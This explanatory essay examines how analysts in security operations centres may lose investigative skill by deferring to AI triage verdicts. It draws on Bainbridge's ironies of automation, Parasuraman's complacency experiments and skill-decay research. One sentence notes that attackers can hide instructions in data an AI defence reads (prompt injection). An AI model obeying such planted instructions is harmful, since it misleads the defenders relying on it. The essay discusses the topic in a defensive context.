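# Skill atrophy from over-reliance on AI recommendations, and why it exposes defences to novel attacks

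## What the claim is and where it came from

Skill atrophy is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. People may be prone to it when they are meant to make a decision but mostly agree with an AI recommendation (a verdict, ranking or proposed action). In computer security, this may also help attackers, who look for whatever a defensive tool misses. If the staff behind the tool can no longer judge for themselves, an attack that gets past the tool may get past them too. Psychologists and engineers described the general problem among chemical plant operators and pilots decades before current AI.

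In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst has spent two years in a company's security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. An AI system investigates each alert first and attaches a verdict. The verdicts have nearly always been right, and the analyst now accepts them out of habit. One night a payroll clerk's laptop opens an encrypted tunnel to a server at a well-known cloud provider. The AI marks the alert harmless because the server has a clean reputation and plenty of legitimate software behaves the same way. The analyst closes the alert while an intruder is using the tunnel to copy the payroll database.

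An alert is an automatic notice that an event has matched a detection rule. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and much of a centre's work is finding the few that aren't. The AI's mistake here was a false negative, which the glossary of the US standards body NIST defines as "Incorrectly classifying malicious activity as benign." People complain about false alarms because they waste time, but a false negative is easy to miss because its closed ticket looks like all the others.

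A good analyst might have used three skills to handle this alert. The first is recognising patterns, such as knowing that software developers open such tunnels all the time but payroll clerks hardly ever do. The second is reasoning about causes, including which program opened the tunnel and what would have to be true for that to be innocent. The third is carrying out procedures, such as tracing the network address to a machine and disconnecting it without destroying evidence. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a US non-profit research company, recommends that centres write down response steps for known kinds of incident and also leave staff free to act on intuition and experience. It recommends threat hunting, an active search for intruders, as one of the best ways to find those whom routine alerts miss.

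*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) documents something like the early months of this story. During fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the researchers built an AI "Companion" that gathers evidence on an alert, reaches a verdict and drafts the closing report. Six analysts used it on the 108 alerts in the study, and 98 of their final reports included some or all of its text. The Companion judged 38 of the alerts benign, and the study's counts imply that the analysts closed all 38 as benign. Near the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

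None of this proves over-reliance. Nobody re-examined the 38 alerts independently, so the analysts may have been right to agree with the Companion. The same analysts deleted its proposed action on 34 other alerts, distrusted its drafts until these came with screenshots of the underlying evidence, and caught an invented domain name by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues find this reassuring about over-trust, but the evidence mostly concerns one kind of error, calling a benign alert malicious. In all seven cases where the verdicts directly conflicted, the Companion's draft called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The payroll case concerns the opposite error, calling a malicious alert benign, and no analyst in the study overturned a benign verdict.

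Tools of this kind are now common. Muncaster (2026), in *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, reports on a survey of 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Many analysts therefore choose for themselves how much to check the tools' output.

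### The argument in five premises

The claim that such habits leave an organisation exposed combines several claims, each of which could be false on its own.

1. People over-rely on AI recommendations. Over-reliance means following or trusting a tool more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. It does not take a clever tool: *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists over-reliance on tools' severity scores among the coping habits of overloaded analysts. The premise would fail if analysts working with AI caught the attacks it misses about as often as equally skilled analysts catch them alone, which a trial with security analysts can test directly.

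2. The skill they stop using fades, or newcomers never learn it. The relevant measure is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the tool switched off. If repeated tests showed long-time users of AI doing as well unaided as comparable colleagues who work by hand, this premise would be wrong.

3. AI tools fail on novel attacks, or attackers go after the tools themselves. A novel attack is one unlike those that a tool's makers built, trained or tuned it to recognise. Brittleness is the name for doing well in ordinary conditions and very badly once conditions leave the expected range. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, add that AI defences are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the AI reads. A tool that caught unfamiliar attacks as reliably as familiar ones, with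 capable people trying to fool it, would refute the premise.

4. Human competence would have limited the damage. Here people are the fallback, the way work continues when a tool is unavailable or no longer trustworthy. The premise is false if practised analysts, given the same alert and the same evidence, miss the attack as often as rusty ones do, or see it too late to matter.

5. The loss goes unnoticed until then. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, reason that a surgeon who keeps operating successfully with AI help has little occasion to wonder how the operation would go without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a firm whose managers discontinued its software for fixed-asset accounting; only then did the staff's lost skill become apparent. The counter-evidence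 would be workplaces that measure unaided performance regularly, or workers who can judge their own decline accurately.

The claim is that when a novel attack defeats the AI, an organisation whose staff have long deferred to it suffers more damage than it would have with the same AI and staff who had kept their skill. Both cases involve AI, so it does not follow that the organisation would be safer without it. The AI may stop far more ordinary attacks than the loss of skill lets through.

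The conclusion depends mainly on premises 2, 3 and 4. It could be true even if premise 1 were false, because an analyst who defers to the tool exactly as much as its record warrants gets no more practice than one who defers too much. Premise 5 explains why nobody repairs the damage in time, but a centre that knew its staff had lost the skill and did nothing would be just as exposed. Macnamara and colleagues allow an exception to premise 3, since people may not need to keep the skill where AI is close to perfect in nearly all circumstances. They doubt that medicine will reach that point, because new viruses and unusual patients keep appearing. In security, attackers create unusual cases deliberately.

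Practitioners usually state the claim more loosely. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, warns that over-reliance could erode the critical thinking, creativity and clear communication that teams need "when there's no playbook". Happe and colleagues argue more precisely that an operator without the expertise may be unable to step in when the AI errs or an adversary manipulates it, and that automating the entry-level sorting of alerts removes the work that would have trained future senior staff. They cite evidence from other fields, mainly medicine.

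### Bainbridge's ironies

They also quote *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the paper to which most writers on the subject trace the argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who thinks of the human operator as slow and unreliable tries to replace the operator with automation, but leaves the operator the tasks that the designer can't automate. The operator then has to handle the rarest and hardest cases, and watch for them, without the everyday work that used to prepare people for both.

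She first considered manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. Such an operator has to act and wait for the result, and cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a minute ago. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has less skill and more to do.

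The confusion about feedback also applies to security analysts, though fine motor control matters little in their work. A rusty analyst who gets an odd result from a log search may not know whether the network is behaving strangely or the search was badly written.

Bainbridge's second line of reasoning, about knowledge held in memory, applies better to the analyst. An operator facing an unusual situation has to invent a strategy, which requires a working understanding of how the process behaves. People retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often (her example is a school subject passed in an exam and ignored since). They also build this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves people with facts they don't fully understand and can't recall when needed.

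She distinguished this long-term knowledge from the operator's picture of what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Even a skilled operator lacks it when suddenly called in to take over from a machine, and must either wait or act on very little information.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills. An automated workplace can therefore run well for years on experience it no longer produces, and problems appear when the experienced operators retire or leave, long after the decision to automate.

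She thought that even asking the operator to watch the machine was hopeless in the way the job was usually arranged. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer can also make decisions faster than a person can check them, using more information, and its owners installed it because it did the job better than the person now checking it. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

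Training is the obvious answer, but the automated systems that most rarely need a human may need the most spent on training, which she called perhaps the final irony. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) turns a version of this argument into an economic model. In its worked example, an organisation with a weaker automated checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker runs and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a much better checker catches 99.3% while it runs, no longer finds practice worth paying for, and catches only 21.5% when it first fails. These percentages come from assumed inputs, and Gan and Gan note that some tools make human expertise more valuable. The model adds that skill can be lost without carelessness,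 because the managers in it foresee the loss and accept it as the cheaper course.

Bainbridge argued from what was then known about memory, attention and process control. She did not compare the same operators before and after automation, and her claim about later operators was a prediction. The plants she described had no adversary. Their equipment failed without intent, whereas an intruder can study a defensive tool and choose the method and time of an attack. Her operators also tend to take over after an alarm, but the payroll case has no alarm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her reasoning to AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer".

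### Three analysts, one missed attack

The record of the payroll alert shows an AI verdict of benign and an analyst's signature. Three different people could have left it.

One is a skilled analyst who did not look at the evidence. Shown it without a verdict, this person would have seen the problem in a minute. This is over-reliance, and it comes in two forms, both of which the psychologist Raja Parasuraman studied at length. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias is using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, and so adopting its errors. A refresher course would not help this analyst, who already has the skill. The remedy is to change how the work is organised, for instance by having analysts record their own view before they see the verdict, or by giving them fewer alerts and more time on each.

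Another analyst opened the logs and saw a payroll machine with a tunnel in the middle of the night, but couldn't work out what it meant. Two years earlier, the same facts would have led them to investigate. This loss of ability is skill atrophy. Telling someone in this position to be more vigilant doesn't help, because they already were. They need practice on cases without the AI's help.

The last joined after the AI arrived and has never investigated an alert from start to finish. This person never gained the skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. A refresher course can't restore a skill that was never learned, so the centre has to provide the apprenticeship this person missed, with cases worked by hand and someone to explain the mistakes. Writers on medicine make the same distinction between "deskilling" and "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*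 credits Berzin and Topol with both terms and with "mis-skilling", which means learning the AI's errors as if they were correct.

The ticket looks identical in all three cases, so only a test can tell them apart. Gan and Gan propose measuring detection with and without the automated checker. An analyst who finds planted attacks with the AI off, but misses them when the AI wrongly labels them harmless, is over-relying on it. An analyst who misses them with the AI off lacks the skill. Earlier scores are needed to show whether they lost it or never had it, and a centre that did no testing before it bought the AI will not have them. A capable and careful analyst with a good score can still fail because they haven't followed recent events on the network. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators who take over without knowing the plant's current state.

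Over-reliance can also lead to skill loss. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists trust out of line with a system's real capability separately from the erosion of human capability, but treats the two as able to interact. An analyst who goes long enough without checking may lose the ability to judge. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes this progression in a workplace case study, where growing reliance led to complacency and then to a loss of skill that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge. The difference between over-reliance and lost skill matters most when an organisation switches the tool off. Over-reliance ends that day, as Macnamara and colleagues observe, but switching the tool off does not restore lost skill. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the resulting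 shortage of skilled staff and reduced confidence in the judgement of those who remain.

Managers at the university centre let only their more experienced analysts use the Companion, to reduce the risk of errors going unnoticed. These analysts all had at least six months in the job, so everyone in the study had learned to investigate alerts before the Companion could do it for them.

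## Parasuraman on complacency, automation bias and skill loss

The skilled analyst who approves an AI verdict without looking at the evidence is much like the people in Raja Parasuraman's experiments. Parasuraman was a psychologist who specialised in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Born in New Delhi in 1950, he trained as an electrical engineer at Imperial College London and took a doctorate in psychology at Aston University in 1976, according to Systems, Man & Cybernetics' *Raja's Life* (2015). He taught at the Catholic University of America from 1982 and at George Mason University from 2004 until his death in 2015. George Mason University's *In Memoriam* (2015) describes his interest in how attention, memory and vigilance affect people who work with automated systems.

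Parasuraman first studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In *Fellow Profile*, an account of his career for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he recalled that conversations in 1980 with Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, did much to interest him in automation. Four of his publications are relevant to the argument about AI and skill: an experiment on complacency (1993), a review of how people use automation (1997), a model for deciding what to automate (2000) and a second review, on complacency and automation bias (2010). These publications mostly concern attention, though he also claimed that automation erodes skill, and later writers often cite him for that claim.

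### The complacency experiment

People in aviation talked about complacency long before anyone measured it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, used the word as a category and defined it partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Wiener called it a state marked by "a low index of suspicion". These definitions describe an attitude but don't show that people who have it catch fewer of a machine's errors.

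Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that they do. Forty people took part in two experiments on a personal-computer flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report for the US Navy.

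Each participant did three tasks at once on a screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges. The gauges' pointers normally wavered around the middle, and participants had to press a key when one settled off-centre. After participants had practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, the researchers had the computer take over the gauge task and told participants to concentrate on the other two. The researchers also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any fault it missed.

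Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and only the pointer showed the fault.

The researchers varied how many faults the computer caught. For some participants it caught 14 of the 16 in every block (87.5%), for others it caught 9 (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The researchers expected a constant rate to do more harm. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that forms at the first encounter and hardens when the device keeps behaving the same way. They thought people would stay more open-minded about how good the automation was if its performance kept changing.

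The groups' detection rates did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but they differed in every later block, and the gap grew. People with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, and they averaged about 82% over the experiment, against about 33% for people whose computer performed steadily. Their tracking and fuel management were no worse. The person and the computer together also caught more faults when the computer's reliability varied.

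Within the steady groups, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block were not significantly worse at catching its failures than people whose computer missed two, which surprised the researchers. The result complicates the usual explanation of complacency, that people stop checking a machine because it has usually been right, since the less reliable computer missed nearly half the faults. The design of the task may partly explain the result. A missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so a participant who was looking at the joystick window got a red light whenever the computer caught a fault but could easily see nothing when it missed one. Analysts get similar feedback from a tool whose false negatives end up as ordinary closed tickets.

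In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the computer's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. The poor monitoring therefore depended on having other tasks to do. This matters in a security operations centre, where an analyst checks a verdict while other alerts wait in the queue.

The experiment differs from that setting. An off-centre pointer is easy to recognise once a person looks at it, whereas an analyst may study an encrypted tunnel for half an hour and still be unsure. A computer that misses one fault in eight is also unreliable by current standards. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even with automation between 99% and 100% reliable, but this experiment did not test reliability above 87.5%.

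### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley, an engineering psychologist at the Honeywell Technology Center, reviewed what was known about people and automation in general. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) grouped the ways people deal with automation under four terms, which most later work has adopted.

Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. An analyst might let an AI tool sort reports of suspicious email, but switch it off for messages to the finance director. Trust, workload and risk all influence such choices, and these factors interact. People also differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley thought it difficult to predict what any one operator would do.

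Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. The analyst who closed the payroll alert because the AI marked it harmless misused the tool in this sense, though without bad intent.

Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. For example, an analyst might mute a detection rule that has produced only false alarms for weeks, then miss the one real intrusion it detects. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers who forget how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a tool examines a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and flags 99% of the malicious events and only 1% of the harmless ones. Those rates look excellent, but the tool raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Because fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, analysts learn from experience to ignore the tool.

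Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate whatever they can without considering how people will perform afterwards. The operator's job becomes whatever is left over, as Bainbridge had also complained. A company does this if it buys an AI triage tool, halves its team of analysts and asks those who remain to approve several hundred verdicts per shift. One of Parasuraman and Riley's examples was a fatal metro collision near Washington in 1996. The operating company had stopped drivers from taking manual control in bad weather, and a train slid past its stop on icy rails into a parked one. Abuse also encourages misuse and disuse, because people have too much to check and not enough reason to trust what they see.

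Parasuraman and Riley named three influences on how well people monitor automation: their workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how clearly it displays its state. All three were present in the 1993 experiment. Participants were busy, they had no reason to reconsider because the computer's reliability was constant, and the green light stayed on while the computer was failing.

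The causes are different when a machine gives advice. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term "automation bias", proposed that people accept a machine's advice to save mental effort, because they see the computer as an authority, or because they feel less responsible when something else shares the decision. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) built a theory on these explanations and described experiments in which the timing of the advice seemed to matter a great deal.

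Participants in those experiments looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one study, a computer gave its answer before the participant did. The researchers told participants that the computer was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants usually overruled the computer when it was wrong, but they still followed its bad advice 27% of the time. They rejected its good advice only 13% of the time. This pattern held whatever accuracy they had been told.

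In related studies, participants gave their own answer before seeing the computer's. At the end they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that seeing the advice first leads to misuse and seeing it afterwards leads to disuse. The comparison is suggestive at best, because one set of studies measured answers to single pictures and the other measured a choice about the whole series. It is still relevant to the proposal that analysts record their own view before they see the AI's verdict. Doing so could protect them from the AI's errors but also make them too reluctant to accept its corrections.

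### A model for deciding what to automate

To avoid abuse, which means automating without regard for people, designers need a way to take people into account. Parasuraman developed one with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the psychologist Christopher Wickens. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. It divides any task into four stages, which roughly follow how a person takes in information and acts on it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

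| Stage | What it involves for the payroll alert | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting the laptop's logs and network records | The analyst searches each log | The tool gathers and filters the records |
| Information analysis | Working out what the records mean | The analyst compares the tunnel with the clerk's normal activity | The tool correlates the events and calculates a risk score |
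| Decision and action selection | Choosing whether to close, escalate or disconnect | The tool lists the options | The tool chooses, and may or may not ask |
| Action implementation | Disconnecting the laptop | The analyst enters the commands | The tool carries them out |

They rated the degree of automation on a ten-point scale that Sheridan had helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer takes it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and it tells the person less and less about what it has done. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. The scale fits decisions best, but Parasuraman and his colleagues thought the other stages also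 run from fully manual to fully automatic.

The university centre's Companion automates much of the gathering and analysis of evidence, but its proposed actions sit near the middle of the decision scale because an analyst can delete them. The stages are useful here because a single label such as "human in the loop" would not distinguish between these levels of automation.

The three authors judge a design first by its effects on the mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on at the moment), complacency and skill degradation of the people who work with it. The designer picks a stage and a provisional level, examines these likely effects, and changes the level if they look bad. The designer then considers further criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do, and may repeat the process several times.

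Parasuraman and his colleagues were fairly comfortable with extensive automation of the first two stages, provided it was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions. Where an error could do serious harm and conditions are unpredictable, they advised a lower level of automation, at which a person still makes the choice. They allowed an exception where nobody could react in time, such as when a combat aircraft is about to hit the ground. An attack that encrypts a company's files within minutes might also qualify. Their advice rests on a trade-off that later researchers measured, in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle.

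They argued that if a machine regularly makes a decision, the operator will eventually become less skilled at making it, and that this matters most when the machine fails. To support this, they cited psychological research on how people forget and lose skills they don't use, and a laboratory simulation in which people operated a robotic arm that moved hazardous materials. When the automation malfunctioned, people who had been working with an intermediate level of decision automation performed better than those who had been working with a higher level.

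The first kind of evidence shows that unused skills fade, but most of it does not involve automation. The robotic arm study does, but it took place over laboratory sessions, and a person may do badly after a malfunction because they have lost track of what the arm is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues treated lost awareness, complacency and lost skill as three separate risks that all leave a person "out of the loop", meaning no longer actively involved in controlling a system. Any of the three could cause poor performance just after a failure.

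The four stages suggest that which skill an analyst loses depends on which stage is automated, a point the general warning about skill leaves out. An analyst whose tool collects all the evidence may forget how to search the logs but still judge their contents well, while one whose tool also supplies the verdict loses practice at judging. Nobody had tested this in security when the model appeared, and it follows more from the reasoning behind the model than from the data.

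### Errors of omission and commission

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the separate bodies of research on complacency and automation bias and argued that they overlapped. The complacency studies mostly put people in charge of a process and measured whether they noticed when the automation failed. Most automation bias studies gave people advice and measured whether they followed it when it was wrong.

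Automation bias produces two types of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, staff may not investigate an intrusion that is visible in the logs because their detection tool raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, often when evidence against it is available. For example, staff may disconnect a healthy server because the tool recommended it.

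The payroll alert falls between an omission error and a commission error. The analyst failed to act against an intruder, but did so because they followed the AI's statement that the alert was harmless. AI triage tools produce many such cases because they explicitly label alerts benign where older systems gave no verdict. An analyst who disagrees has to contradict the tool, whereas with an older system they would only have had to judge the alert themselves.

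A laboratory experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 shows how large the two effects can be. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, and some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Those with the computer missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while those without it missed 3% of them. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges in front of them were accurate.

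Dzindolet and colleagues begin their report with an accident that resembles an error of commission. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near the city. The flight computer listed a beacon at Bogotá first, and the crew selected the first entry out of habit. The aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá, which was well behind it, and soon afterwards flew into a mountain.

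Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias through attention. A person with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them, and can easily give less to a machine that seems to be working well. Usually nothing bad happens. The person takes this as confirmation that the machine needs little watching, and watches it even less. Noticing a failure can reverse this process, but someone who is paying little attention is unlikely to notice one. The system's features, the workload and the person's tendency to trust machines all affect how far the process goes.

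The account also covers people who do look at the evidence. In some of Manzey's experiments, participants opened every reading they needed to check a computer's diagnosis and still accepted it when the readings contradicted it. They had looked at the readings without thinking about them. A log showing that an analyst opened the evidence is therefore weak proof that the analyst checked it, and a manager who measures checking by clicks could be badly misled.

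Expertise gave little protection against complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. In one simulator study, experienced airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, though their other instruments showed no sign of a fire. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

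Experts who make these errors can often do the task well when the machine is off, so a security team could protect its analysts' skills with regular practice and still find them approving wrong verdicts when they are busy. The conclusion about training has an exception. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper, some participants experienced failures of a computerised adviser during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced the failures checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely.

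### The dispute over "complacency"

The term "complacency" has drawn criticism since researchers began to use it. It sounds like a character fault, and an investigator who writes "the analyst was complacent" may see no need to investigate further. In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not in itself show that someone was watching too little. A person with many things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong, and will therefore occasionally miss a failure.

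Suppose an AI tool marks 10,000 alerts as benign in a month and is wrong about ten of them. The analysts have time to re-examine 500, which they choose at random. On average, they will find 0.5 errors and miss 9.5. Even if they carry out this reasonable plan perfectly, anyone who looks only at the missed attacks will conclude that they were complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued that to show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often an ideal observer would have checked, and then show that the real person checked less often.

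The 1993 experiment measured how many failures participants detected, and inferred from the missed ones that they weren't looking. The researchers had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, so some of the neglect came from following instructions.

Its results are still hard to explain as participants sensibly saving effort. Someone doing that should check a computer that misses seven faults in ten minutes more often than one that misses two, but the participants with the less reliable computer caught no larger share of its failures. Those with the alternating computer monitored better under the same instructions, with no measurable loss on the other tasks. These results don't identify the ideal rate of checking, but they suggest that the participants with the steady computers were well below it.

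Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of the criticism. They proposed using the term "complacency" only when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some standard requires, and this visibly worsens performance, for example through a missed or late response. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had already set such a standard in their 2008 experiment. Participants ran a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed its faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers had established which readings a person would need to see to verify it. Participants opened fewer readings than they needed. The researchers could measure this even when the diagnosis was correct and no harm resulted, so their measure did not depend on hindsight.

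That reply works for a laboratory, where a complete check takes a few seconds and the designers know what it consists of. An analyst may have no agreed list of evidence to examine, and fully investigating every benign verdict would defeat the purpose of the tool. To call an analyst complacent fairly, a centre would have to decide in advance how much checking it expected and allow enough time for it. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two other critics, doubted that "complacency" explains anything, since it can just rename the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The attention account partly meets their objection because it makes predictions that could prove false, such as that people will monitor well when they have nothing else to do. It also shifts much of the responsibility from the analyst to whoever set the workload.

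### Parasuraman as a source for skill loss

Researchers sometimes list "skill degradation" among the known problems of automation and cite Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review. The review's abstract mentions failures of monitoring and biased decisions as results of over-reliance, but not loss of skill. The 2000 model does discuss loss of skill and can fairly be cited for the warning, but it adds no evidence beyond the studies it cites.

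The final twenty minutes of the 1993 experiment come closest to demonstrating skill loss. In the version they described in 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues shut off the computer's monitoring after 100 minutes to simulate a catastrophic failure. Participants who had worked with a steady computer improved, but they still caught fewer faults than those who had worked with the alternating one. All of them had performed well by hand during practice, so automation might appear to have damaged their ability in under two hours.

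A simpler explanation is that they kept neglecting the gauges. They had spent most of the experiment on the joystick and the fuel tanks, and nothing in their results shows that they could no longer recognise an off-centre pointer. To detect a loss of skill, the researchers would have had to test them on the gauges alone and compare that score with their earlier one. The second experiment in the 1993 paper suggests that people do very well under those conditions, though it did not test the same people after a long period of automation.

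Another study in the 1992 report did compare manual performance before and after automation. Twenty-four young adults worked on the same three tasks in ten-minute blocks. Eighteen did the tasks by hand, then with one task automated, then by hand again, and repeated the sequence four times. The other six formed a control group that never had automation. Parasuraman and colleagues found no sustained decline in manual performance. It did not differ significantly before and after the automated blocks, or between the automated groups and the control group.

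Neither this null result nor the 1993 experiment shows whether relying on automation causes skill atrophy. The null result came from groups of only six people, and ten minutes is too short to expect a skill to fade. Still, the study directly measured people's manual performance after a machine had done the work, and it found no harm. Parasuraman's later test of temporary returns to manual control was again about monitoring. When he listed his main contributions to the field for *Fellow Profile*, he included empirical studies of trust and complacency but did not mention skill loss.

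His experiments therefore support the first premise of the AI security argument, that people over-rely on machine recommendations, but leave open the second, that they lose skill as a result. Complacency appeared in his laboratory within about twenty minutes, and the same experiments suggest that a lighter workload might remove it just as quickly. Skill loss would take far longer to develop, and Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that it remained to be seen whether longer periods of automation had harmful effects.

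## How unused skills fade, and what pilots show

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how long people keep a skill they have stopped using. They usually train people, test them, and test them again after weeks or months without practice. Little of this research involves automation, but it gives a rough idea of how quickly skills fade and which fade most. Studies of airline pilots help show whether skills also fade in people who work every day while a machine does part of the job.

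### What practice maintains

With practice, people replace slow reasoning with memory. A child adds two and two by counting on fingers, while an adult knows the answer. Similarly, an experienced analyst knows without working it out that a payroll clerk has little reason to open an encrypted tunnel.

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork argued in 1992 that disuse makes a memory harder to retrieve without necessarily erasing it. A rusty analyst may not remember which log shows the program behind a connection, but recognise the answer when a colleague mentions it. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Is AI making us stupid?*. They expect people who hand a whole task to AI to lose the skills it involves. They think basic abilities such as attention and working memory may hold up better, because even deliberate training barely changes them. If they are right, an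 analyst who relied on AI for years could keep those basic abilities but become worse at investigating alerts.

Well-learned movements tend to last longer than the knowledge needed for diagnosis. People usually practise them far beyond the first success, until they need little attention, and each movement supplies the cue for the next. When the aircraft drifts left, for example, the pilot corrects to the right. Diagnosis offers fewer cues. The analyst has to recall what normal activity looks like, think of several possible causes and remember what evidence would tell them apart, and forgetting one item can spoil the result.

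In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all practice for four months and tested them again. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

Thinking has an advantage over movement because people can rehearse it in their heads. Someone who supervises a machine could therefore stay in practice by working out each answer before looking at the machine's.

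### How much people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It combines 178 results covering 8,719 people. Each result compares performance just after training with performance after a period without practice. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores ordinarily differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who has lost that much does worse than about 83% of people fresh from training.

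They reported that the loss grew from almost nothing on the day of training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, but not steadily. Studies with gaps of one to seven days already showed an average loss of about 1.0, while those with gaps of one to three months showed only 0.65. Only three results covered more than a year. The studies also used different tasks, so differences in difficulty could easily mask the effect of time.

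The type of task made a clearer difference. Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, and by 0.75 on physical ones. It fell by 1.00 when researchers counted errors and by 0.32 when they timed the task. For an analyst, judging an alert is a cognitive task in which correctness matters most, so both comparisons suggest that this skill is among those that fade more.

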